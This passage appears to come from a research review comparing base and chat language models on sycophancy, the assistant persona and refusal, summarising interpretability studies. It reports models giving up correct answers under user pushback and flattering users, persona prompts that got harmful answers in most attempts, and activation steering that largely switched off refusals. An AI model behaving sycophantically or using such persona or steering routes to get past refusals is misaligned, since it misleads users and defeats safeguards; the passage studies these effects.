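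Several simple explanations did not account for the gap. The rerun had omitted a phrase that opened the assistant's answer in the original test, but restoring it raised davinci's score only from 53.7% to 56.7% and slightly lowered that of another base model, davinci-002. Counting how often the matching answer was more likely, instead of averaging its probability, also made little difference. Some readers suspected that Anthropic's models without preference training had already learned from examples of a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not.

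Differences in the pretraining data are the most plausible remaining explanation. Perez and colleagues pointed out that web text contains many discussions between people with similar views. A base model that has learned this pattern will predict agreement after a stated opinion, while one trained on more arguments may not. If so, the high scores reflect how conversations tend to go in the training data, and it is misleading to call them "deference to the user".

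Newer base models fall between these two extremes. Yang and colleagues found that the base versions of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B matched the user's opinion 71% to 72% of the time, averaged over politics, philosophy and language research. The chat versions matched it 92% to 94% of the time. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that an older Google model, Flan-PaLM 8B, repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model. So a base model may be neutral on these questions or clearly inclined to agree, and chat training usually makes it agree more often.

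### Separating influence from certainty

For factual questions, the share of answers that change is a poor measure of how much a suggestion influences the model. A model that was almost sure of its answer may keep it even though the suggestion had a large effect. Yao and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer a over the suggested answer x:

gap = ln p(a) − ln p(x)

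The push is the part of this lead that the suggestion removes:

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The answer can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives Mercury a probability of 0.70 and Venus 0.20, while a chat model gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The gaps are 1.25 and 4.58. If "I think the answer is B" produces a push of 2 in both models, the base model switches to Venus and the chat model doesn't. A simple count would make the chat model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both models equally. (These numbers are invented.)

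Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on four sets of questions. Chat training made the lead of the models' preferred answers two to twenty times larger but changed accuracy much less. As a result, chat models changed their answers less often than their base models after a single suggestion, although the suggestion influenced them no less.

The base models also distinguished between sources. A professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers picked ten such comparisons and checked whether base and finished models ordered the sources the same way. The models agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

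This is good evidence that base models already respond to a source's standing, but the effect is small. Merely mentioning a letter, as in "One of the listed options is B", raised its probability too. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention, and the professor or the user added only about one logit (one unit of log-odds). Much of the apparent deference in base models is therefore priming by a letter in the prompt. After chat training, the professor and the user had much more influence in three of the lineages, but not in the Llama 3.1 lineage.

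Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion with several of the same models. They tested seven misleading cues, including suggested answers, irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples, and counted the questions on which a cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the one the cue pointed to. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a chat model. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 also rarely switched. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 switches as a base model and about 3,680 as a chat model.

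The distinction between push and gap doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, although Yao and colleagues suggest that it does. In their own single-turn tests, the base models switched more often than the chat models. Some of the difference may come from counting only questions that a model answers correctly without the cue, which gives a base model that struggles with the format fewer chances to switch. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2's switching rate on those questions also rose, from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

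The choice of cue probably matters too. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions would make the chat model switch answers, and whether the cue improved that prediction. Across four model families, a suggested answer improved it by 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while five other cues improved it by only 0.03 on average. The suggested answer therefore affected the base models' activations, which fits the push that Yao and colleagues measured, even though it rarely changed their answers.

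### Dropping an answer when the user objects

Yao and colleagues found a sharper difference between base and chat models when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the original lead. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in any fifth, and base Qwen 2.5 exceeded that only on the questions with the smallest leads. The released chat models abandoned more than half of their correct answers with small leads, and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest leads.

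These base models received the second turn in a chat template, whose markers they may not have been trained on. A model that couldn't process the template properly might repeat its previous letter and so appear resistant. The base models changed their answers more often when they were less sure, which is evidence against pure repetition but doesn't rule out some. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter, so the researchers excluded it.

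Yang and colleagues report almost the opposite. The three base models they tested changed from a correct to an incorrect answer in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. But the objections they used were much stronger. Each proposed a specific wrong answer, and some added an invented expert, argument or journal article. Half also came before the question instead of after an answer.

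The labels in the base models' prompts may have raised the rate further. After the objection, the transcript ended with "Revised Answer:". In most documents, a revised answer differs from the original, so a base model that changed its answer was following a strong hint from the label. Yang and colleagues also counted every change to an incorrect answer, whether or not the user had proposed that answer. Small base models make many ordinary mistakes on a second attempt, and these would count as sycophancy.

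The two studies' results are closer when the objections are similar. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", Yao and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half of the questions, however sure it had been. Yang and colleagues' figure for the same model was 59%. So base models don't always hold firm under pushback. The three that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers when the objection suggested no other answer, but Genadi and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way about half the time even then.

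### Praise and validation

There is little evidence on praise in base models. The closest measure is ELEPHANT, a test that Yang and colleagues used to score advice on personal problems. One of its scores, validation, records whether an answer offers the person emotional support. Such support is related to flattery but is often appropriate.

On open-ended advice questions, the base models validated the person in 22% to 30% of answers, close to the 19% for human volunteers. After supervised fine-tuning, the models did so in 65% to 84% of answers. Many of the base models' answers were malformed, and a coherence check kept only 15% to 48% of them, so the exact increase is uncertain.

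Base models accepted the assumptions in a person's question in 80% to 86% of answers, compared with 63% for the volunteers. Chat training raised this rate only modestly. The study suggests that chat models learn most of their reassuring manner in chat training, but already tend to accept questionable premises before it.

### How training could add or amplify sycophancy

Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants, then examined the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for preference training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People, and the models trained to imitate their judgements, sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

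A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the model's implicit reward for an answer y is

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability of the answer before this training, π(y) is the probability after it, and β controls how far the model may move. For an agreeing answer y₁ and a correcting answer y₂, rearranging gives

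π(y₁) / π(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Suppose the model initially agrees 10% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 9. An extra reward of 2β for agreeing multiplies those odds by about 7.4, and the model then agrees 45% of the time. Preference training multiplies an existing tendency, but that tendency can start out too small for a test of the earlier model to detect.

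A well-known incident has strengthened the case that training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The blogger Willison found OpenAI's first explanation thin but praised the second, which described in detail how the company trains and tests its updates. Yang and colleagues list the second explanation among the works that attribute sycophancy to human ratings and the reward models trained on them. However, OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints that outsiders would need to measure how much each training stage contributed.

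Open models make that comparison possible. Yang and colleagues tested three families of them at each stage. The scores in the table are percentages, and a higher score means a more sycophantic model.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
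| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matches the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Tülu 3's base model is Llama 3.1 8B. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it isn't the main cause of sycophancy. They emphasise that every model already had at least 85% of its final score after supervised fine-tuning. For opinions, that figure overstates how much of the tendency was already present, because a neutral score is 50%, not zero. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after supervised fine-tuning and 43.5 at the end, so only about two thirds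 of its final tendency was present at the earlier stage. Most of the later rise came from the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of preference training in the same OLMo 3 model. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all its models answered correctly and 11 ways of objecting. When challenged, the model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The comparison did not include the base model.

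They attribute the change to the models that wrote the training answers. For about half of the comparisons, OLMo 3's developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, while training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so this is strong evidence that preference training caused the change.

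Only 11 training examples, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Blank and colleagues infer that small differences across the whole dataset passed on the tendency to give in, which a developer would not have found by searching the data for sycophantic replies.

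The results for OLMo 3 can both be right. Yang and colleagues used free-form questions and objections forceful enough to change 60.5% of answers before DPO, which left less room for an increase. In Tülu 3, whose preferred answers came from a wider mix of models, both studies found that sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu's data with the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers.

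Supervised fine-tuning has a similar complication. Yang and colleagues point out that developers used other chat models that had already gone through preference training to write much of their fine-tuning data. Human preferences could thus influence a new model through this data before its own preference training begins.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy is a single mechanism. If it were, steering a model towards agreement should also make it more flattering. They used simple arithmetic and factual claims. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might agree or disagree, with or without a compliment. From the residual stream at the end of a sentence, they computed mean-difference directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement with a true claim, and praise.

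In Qwen3 30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The early layers seem to represent whether the answer agrees with the user, and later layers also represent whether the user is right.

Steering supported the separation. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger change in the other two behaviours was 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The researchers wrote the compliments themselves, so their praise direction comes from text that contains praise, not from cases in which the model itself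 produced flattery, although steering with it did produce praise.

The main experiments covered only chat models. They therefore establish separate directions in those models but not whether chat training created them.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examines how a user's opinion displaces a correct answer. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, in seven models of about 7 billion parameters, the preferred output shifts in the late layers, and then a deeper divergence appears in the model's representations. Claimed expertise had a negligible effect, apparently because the models did not represent it internally. This is in tension with the professor's influence in Yao and colleagues' own tests. *When Truth Is Overridden* used activation patching, which gives its account some causal support, but it did not compare base and chat versions of the same model.

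Gupta and colleagues did make that comparison. In five chat models, they computed directions from the difference between prompts on which the model followed a cue and prompts on which it resisted. These directions were most informative between 55% and 74% of the way through the network. Subtracting them had a modest effect, restoring the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had misled the model, compared with under 5% for random directions.

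In four of the five families, the base models' directions had a similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 to the chat models'. Gupta and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens and reorients a weak signal. But these base models rarely followed the cues, so the researchers had to sort the prompts by what the chat model did. There is little reason to expect a base model to separate prompts by another model's mistakes. Despite the low similarity, the base models could therefore still have a direction for agreement that a different contrast would find.

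Other contrasts do yield such a direction. Yang and colleagues compared activations at the answer letter, where the only difference was whether the letter matched the user's opinion. They computed directions this way for base and finished models, used them to score the training data, and reached the same broad conclusions with both. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, report that directions for character traits, including sycophancy, form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining and can still steer the finished chat model.

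None of these experiments shows that sycophancy depends on the template tokens. Gupta and colleagues read only the final position of the prompt, which in a chat template is normally a template token. They didn't compare it with the user's last word, so their results don't show whether the relevant information gathers there. Yao and colleagues ran chat models on plain text, and suggestions made before the answer still influenced every model, so the template isn't necessary for that effect. They tested later objections only in the chat template, so their results don't show whether a chat model would give way as readily in a plain-text transcript.

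## The assistant persona and how much of it base models contain

Researchers can provoke a refusal or a sycophantic answer and count how often it occurs. The assistant persona is harder to measure because it is the character behind all of a chat model's answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

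Researchers can measure the assistant persona in a chat model by asking it what it is, rating the tone of its answers, and giving it another role to see whether it still describes itself as an AI. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told the chat model Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and then asked for its name. It gave its own name and its developer's instead of inventing a human one. They also measured default tone and found Gemma's assistant calm and methodical, Qwen's more like a teacher, and Llama's warmer and more diplomatic.

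### An assistant in a document

A base model can play an assistant in a plain-text transcript, as it did in the refusal experiments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this the traditional way to get a rudimentary assistant from a base model. In 2021, Askell and colleagues strengthened the effect by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

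We can think of the model's prediction as a mixture over the characters c who might be writing the next piece of text:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) × p(text | prompt, c)

This is an idealisation, since a network need not contain anything like a list of characters, but it separates how a character would write, p(text | prompt, c), from how likely that character is to be the one writing, p(c | prompt). A prompt containing fourteen helpful conversations makes a helpful assistant much more likely to be the one writing. If the prompt is the opening of an encyclopaedia article, the same base model gives that character almost no probability.

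The assistant is a chat model's default character because the model gives it nearly all the weight once the template marks the start of the assistant's turn, even without a description of the assistant, and often even when the prompt asks for a different character. A good answer from a base model in a transcript shows that the model can write as an assistant, but not that the assistant is its default. Recent base models may also have learned to write this way from chatbot conversations in their training data, which complicates the persona results as it did the refusal results.

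### Turning a trait into a direction

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, introduced a way to get a direction from only a description of a character trait. A language model writes questions that might bring out the trait and pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The chat model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vector is the mean-difference direction between the two sets of answers. Adding it strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the direction to see whether further training is changing a model's character.

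Lu and colleagues used the same instruction-writing procedure for 240 traits and averaged the activations over all tokens of the answers. Because the answers consist of ordinary words, a researcher can have a base model read them and take the same average. The refusal direction, by contrast, came from template tokens, which documents lack.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from early pretraining could still steer the finished OLMo 3. They conclude that analyses of the base model carry over to the chat model, and that chat training only adjusts how strongly a trait shows, with most of the suppression happening during preference training. Their result is good evidence that a direction for a trait such as sycophancy keeps its meaning through chat training. It is weaker evidence about the model's default character, because steering shows that a model can be pushed towards a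 trait, but not how much of the trait it has without steering.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the default character by comparing it with many others. They wrote five system messages for each of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Three chat models each answered 240 questions under every message, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over all answer tokens to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers given without a role.

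They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. It was very similar in all three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end of this component, but well inside the range on the others.

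The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference of means for other models, because their first component may not concern the assistant.

Researchers tested how firmly the models keep their default persona by steering them away from the assistant in 50 roles that they normally combine with being an AI, such as lawyer or debugger. All three models then took on other identities more often. Qwen tended to present itself as human, claiming a birthplace or years of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This suggests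 that the steering direction affects both self-description and tone, at least at the strengths tested.

Acting like an assistant and self-describing as an AI can also be induced separately. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered a chat model with individual sparse-autoencoder latents while it was playing a role. One latent turned the character into an overeager assistant, and another made it describe itself as an AI or a language model. A few latents made the model comment on the role as the assistant, in most cases even after it had already replied in character. The Assistant Axis therefore probably combines several components, and a base model could contain some of them without the rest.

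It is also fairly easy to move a model out of its default assistant persona without access to its activations. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that told the models to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of these succeeded, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the harmful question alone. Steering towards the assistant lowered the success rate considerably. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and they refused only slightly more often.

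They also tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when an activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis v (with v scaled to length one):

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If h · v is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to bring the activation up to the threshold, but if h · v is 6, it changes nothing. Applying the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and thresholds using the same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

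Ordinary conversation could also move the models away from the assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted when a user confided emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well (53% to 77% of the variance), but predicted the change from the previous answer poorly. The model's character in each answer therefore seems to depend mainly on what it has just read, and the assistant persona seems closer to a strong default than to a fixed identity.

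### The axis in base models

Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, so Lu and colleagues ran it on the chat version's answers and repeated the analysis. The first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99, but average activations from one layer usually have a large part in common whatever the text is about. The components are better evidence because Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall mean before computing them.

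The base model only read text in this comparison. The answers of a bard and an analyst differ in vocabulary and style, and a network that predicts text well should represent such differences. The result shows that the base model distinguishes the assistant from other characters when it reads their answers, but not that it would produce the assistant on its own.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models document-style openings that don't say who is speaking, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength.

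Steering towards the assistant end of the axis produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and far fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

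The first half of that inference is well supported because the direction had a sensible effect in both base models. The second half is weaker because the absence of AI speakers could come from the prompt. Hardly anyone who writes "My job is to" in an ordinary document is an AI. Steering the base models inside a transcript that includes an AI would be a better test.

### Does refusal depend on the persona?

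If the assistant refuses because of its character, changing the character should change the refusals. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers). They computed a refusal direction at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. For what they call a compliant persona, they took the difference, at the same token, between answers under eight system messages that encourage full, direct answers and answers under eight that discourage them.

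They then gave the models 313 other harmful requests. In every condition except the baseline, they added the persona direction at layer 20. In most conditions, they also either added the refusal direction or ablated the persona direction at a particular layer.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B: requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
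| The same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| The same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| The same, with persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| The same, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| The same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
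| The same, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| The same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the models compute refusal in earlier layers, and that the persona then determines in the late layers whether they express it. They regard the recovery after removing the persona direction as their strongest evidence, and highlight the 96.8% at layer 20. But at that layer the removal came immediately after the addition. With v as the persona direction and v̂ as the same direction scaled to length one, the two steps together give

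(x + αv) − v̂(v̂ · (x + αv)) = x − v̂(v̂ · x)

Removal cancels the added vector completely, so refusals were bound to return unless the model needed its own component along v̂ to refuse. The result shows that Llama refuses almost as often without that component. Removal at layer 18 could not have worked because the vector had not yet been added. The peak at layer 20 therefore reflects where the researchers intervened more than where the model controls refusal.

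The removal at layer 22 is stronger evidence for the claim that the added vector acts late. The vector had already passed through two layers by then, and removing it still restored most of Llama's refusals, so most of its effect must arise after layer 22.

The order of the additions is also a problem. The refusal direction failed when it was added before the persona direction and partly worked when it was added after. That fits a late gate, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the later of two opposing pushes has more influence. Zhong and Li checked that adding the refusal direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. Even so, the early addition seems to have disturbed Llama's answers in some other way. A safety classifier rated 98% of them unsafe, while another judge found almost no usable harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early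 can cause a separate failure.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents a persona. Several of the discouraging system messages tell the model to refuse, deflect or withhold information, so the direction partly contrasts answering with refusing. Its similarity to the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the two are distinct. But Joad and colleagues found that even quite dissimilar directions can cause refusals, so a low similarity doesn't rule out a shared function. The direction was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with similarities of 0.10 and 0.13.

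In Llama, 42% of the steered answers counted as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful and were typically incoherent or off topic, so steering did not simply make the model compliant. The same steering left answers to 50 harmless questions intact. The experiment supports the claim that a direction for willingness to answer can override refusal, mainly through the late layers. That claim is narrower than the title, and the experiment doesn't show that a chat model's normal refusals depend on the assistant persona. The persona prompts of Lu and colleagues are better evidence for some dependence, because changing the character alone led the models to give answers they would otherwise have withheld.

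### Persona latents from a base-model dictionary

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment most directly challenges the idea that base-model tools miss the persona. In emergent misalignment, a chat model trained further on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by training it on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

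To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They expected the relevant representations to form in pretraining, so they trained the autoencoder on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model as it processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. They then applied the autoencoder unchanged to the chat model, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers measured which latents became more active on 44 test questions, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 that increased most. Ten stood out. The most effective one, which they named "toxic persona", responds in pretraining documents to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the misaligned versions. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

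The toxic persona latent, which came from a dictionary that had never been fitted to a conversation, also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in these experiments. It gave an earlier warning than the models' behaviour did. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

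This clearly counts against the general claim that base-model dictionaries cannot capture the mechanisms of chat models. But to identify these ten latents as important among 2.1 million, Wang and colleagues had to compare two chat models on questions that brought out the problem. Villains and sarcastic narrators are also common in documents, while a polite AI that names its developer is much rarer, and the experiment was not designed to find one. Wang and colleagues expect that longer and broader training may require crosscoders.

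Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the chat model Qwen 2.5 14B on identical answers twice, once after a system message describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The words were the same, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. This gave a direction for each of four unrelated subjects without using a feature dictionary, and the directions overlapped far more than chance would predict.

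When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. When he added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. However, removing the directions during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have avoided broad misalignment partly because the training failed. Nadaf started from a chat model, so his results show that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that it existed before chat training.

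### Selecting a character or building one

Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that chat training then selects and refines one of them. On this view, chat training mostly changes p(c | prompt) in the mixture above. Alternatively, chat training may build mechanisms for the assistant that no character in the base model had.

If selection is right, the assistant's traits should correspond to directions that already work in the base model. Training on one trait should also bring along others that tend to occur in the same kind of person. Marks and colleagues describe each training example as evidence about who is answering. For a request x and an answer y,

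p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

Suppose that the odds of a malicious programmer against an ordinary one are 1 to 999, and that the malicious one inserts a security flaw 50 times as often. After two flawed answers the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have written it, and the odds would stay where they were. (These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not literally perform this calculation.)

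Experiments partly support both predictions. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but the effect largely disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment from GPT-4o with just 35 training steps, even when the new examples were correct health advice rather than code. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if training switches the model between existing characters than if it destroys newly built mechanisms. But Nadaf did not find the expected difference in the final answers of his smaller model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of those answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material.

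Chat models also have habits that are easier to explain as inherited from the base model. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues regard this as a trace of the human characters from which the model drew its assistant persona. The example is suggestive, but a model could also pick up the phrasing from ordinary health articles without simulating a human author.

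If training constructs the persona, some parts of it should have no counterpart in the base model, and training should be able to add combinations of traits that no existing character has. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports something like this. After fine-tuning on stories about human characters, the assistant took on some of their traits, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. No coherent character from pretraining is likely to have had that habit. But the transfer of traits from story characters to the assistant also suggests that the model represents the two in a similar way.

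A stricter version of selection also predicts that the assistant's preferences affect only its own turns, just as playing a role shouldn't change what an actor expects other people to say. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested this with prompts in which a user announces that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless or a harmful task. Each prompt stops just before the user reports the result. Nguyen used 100 pairs of tasks and varied their order and which side of the coin each task was assigned to.

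A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal weight, and the base models of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 came close to that. Most of the chat models favoured the harmless task, with a probability of about 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B and about 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was not consistently stronger in the chat template than in plain text, so it doesn't depend on the template's special markers. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the effect first appeared during preference training. It never appeared in the Think version, whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct.

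Nguyen also tested versions of the chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice. Two of the three Llama 3.1 8B versions reversed the preference and favoured the harmful task, although the user requests in their training data were all ordinary. The bias therefore seems to depend on the assistant's character rather than on what the model has learned about users.

These results are hard to explain if chat training leaves the base predictor unchanged. Nguyen offers two explanations without choosing between them. The assistant may still be a character, but one that affects how the model represents the other speaker. Or chat training may have given the whole network preferences, so that the character is no longer separate from the predictor. A third possibility is that the model tends to avoid harmful continuations, whoever is speaking. Testing coin flips between people who have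 nothing to do with an assistant would help rule this out, but Nguyen has not yet done so.

Proponents of selection are cautious about how much it explains. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the idea, leaves open whether chat training also creates goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the account will hold as chat training becomes longer and more intensive. Some versions don't require training to choose one ready-made character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the assistant as a composite of fragments from many speakers, and Lu and colleagues call it an amalgamation.

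The composite version fits the evidence best. Base models contain directions for many of the assistant's traits and for the characters it can turn into, and these directions still work in chat models. So far, there is much less evidence that base models contain the particular combination of traits that makes up the assistant, its description of itself as an AI, or its influence on the user's turn. Nguyen's base models, for instance, were given only the user's announcement, which didn't establish what the assistant was like. If a base model favoured the harmless task after a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, then prompting would be enough to produce even the influence on the user's turn, and there would be less reason to think that chat training adds new machinery.

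## How safety information gathers at the chat template's tokens

A base model and a chat model could contain the same directions but use them at different places in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues searched for refusal directions only at the post-instruction tokens, and found effective ones there. Testing whether chat models rely on these tokens requires comparing them with the words of the request.

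Leong and colleagues made that comparison in six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They call the result "template-anchored safety alignment", meaning that the models' first decision about a harmful request depends mainly on information gathered from the request at the template tokens.

### Attention moves from the request to the template

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. Leong and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. They did this separately for each model because each model family splits text into tokens differently. Each position in one prompt then has a counterpart in the other, which makes it possible to copy activations from one to the other.

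They looked at the last token of the prompt, T, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation there. For one attention head and one region R of the prompt, they added up the attention that T pays to the region and averaged the sum over N requests:

α(R) = (1/N) Σ over requests Σ over i in R of a(T, i)

The attention shift is the difference between the two kinds of request:

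δ(R) = α(R) for harmful requests − α(R) for harmless requests

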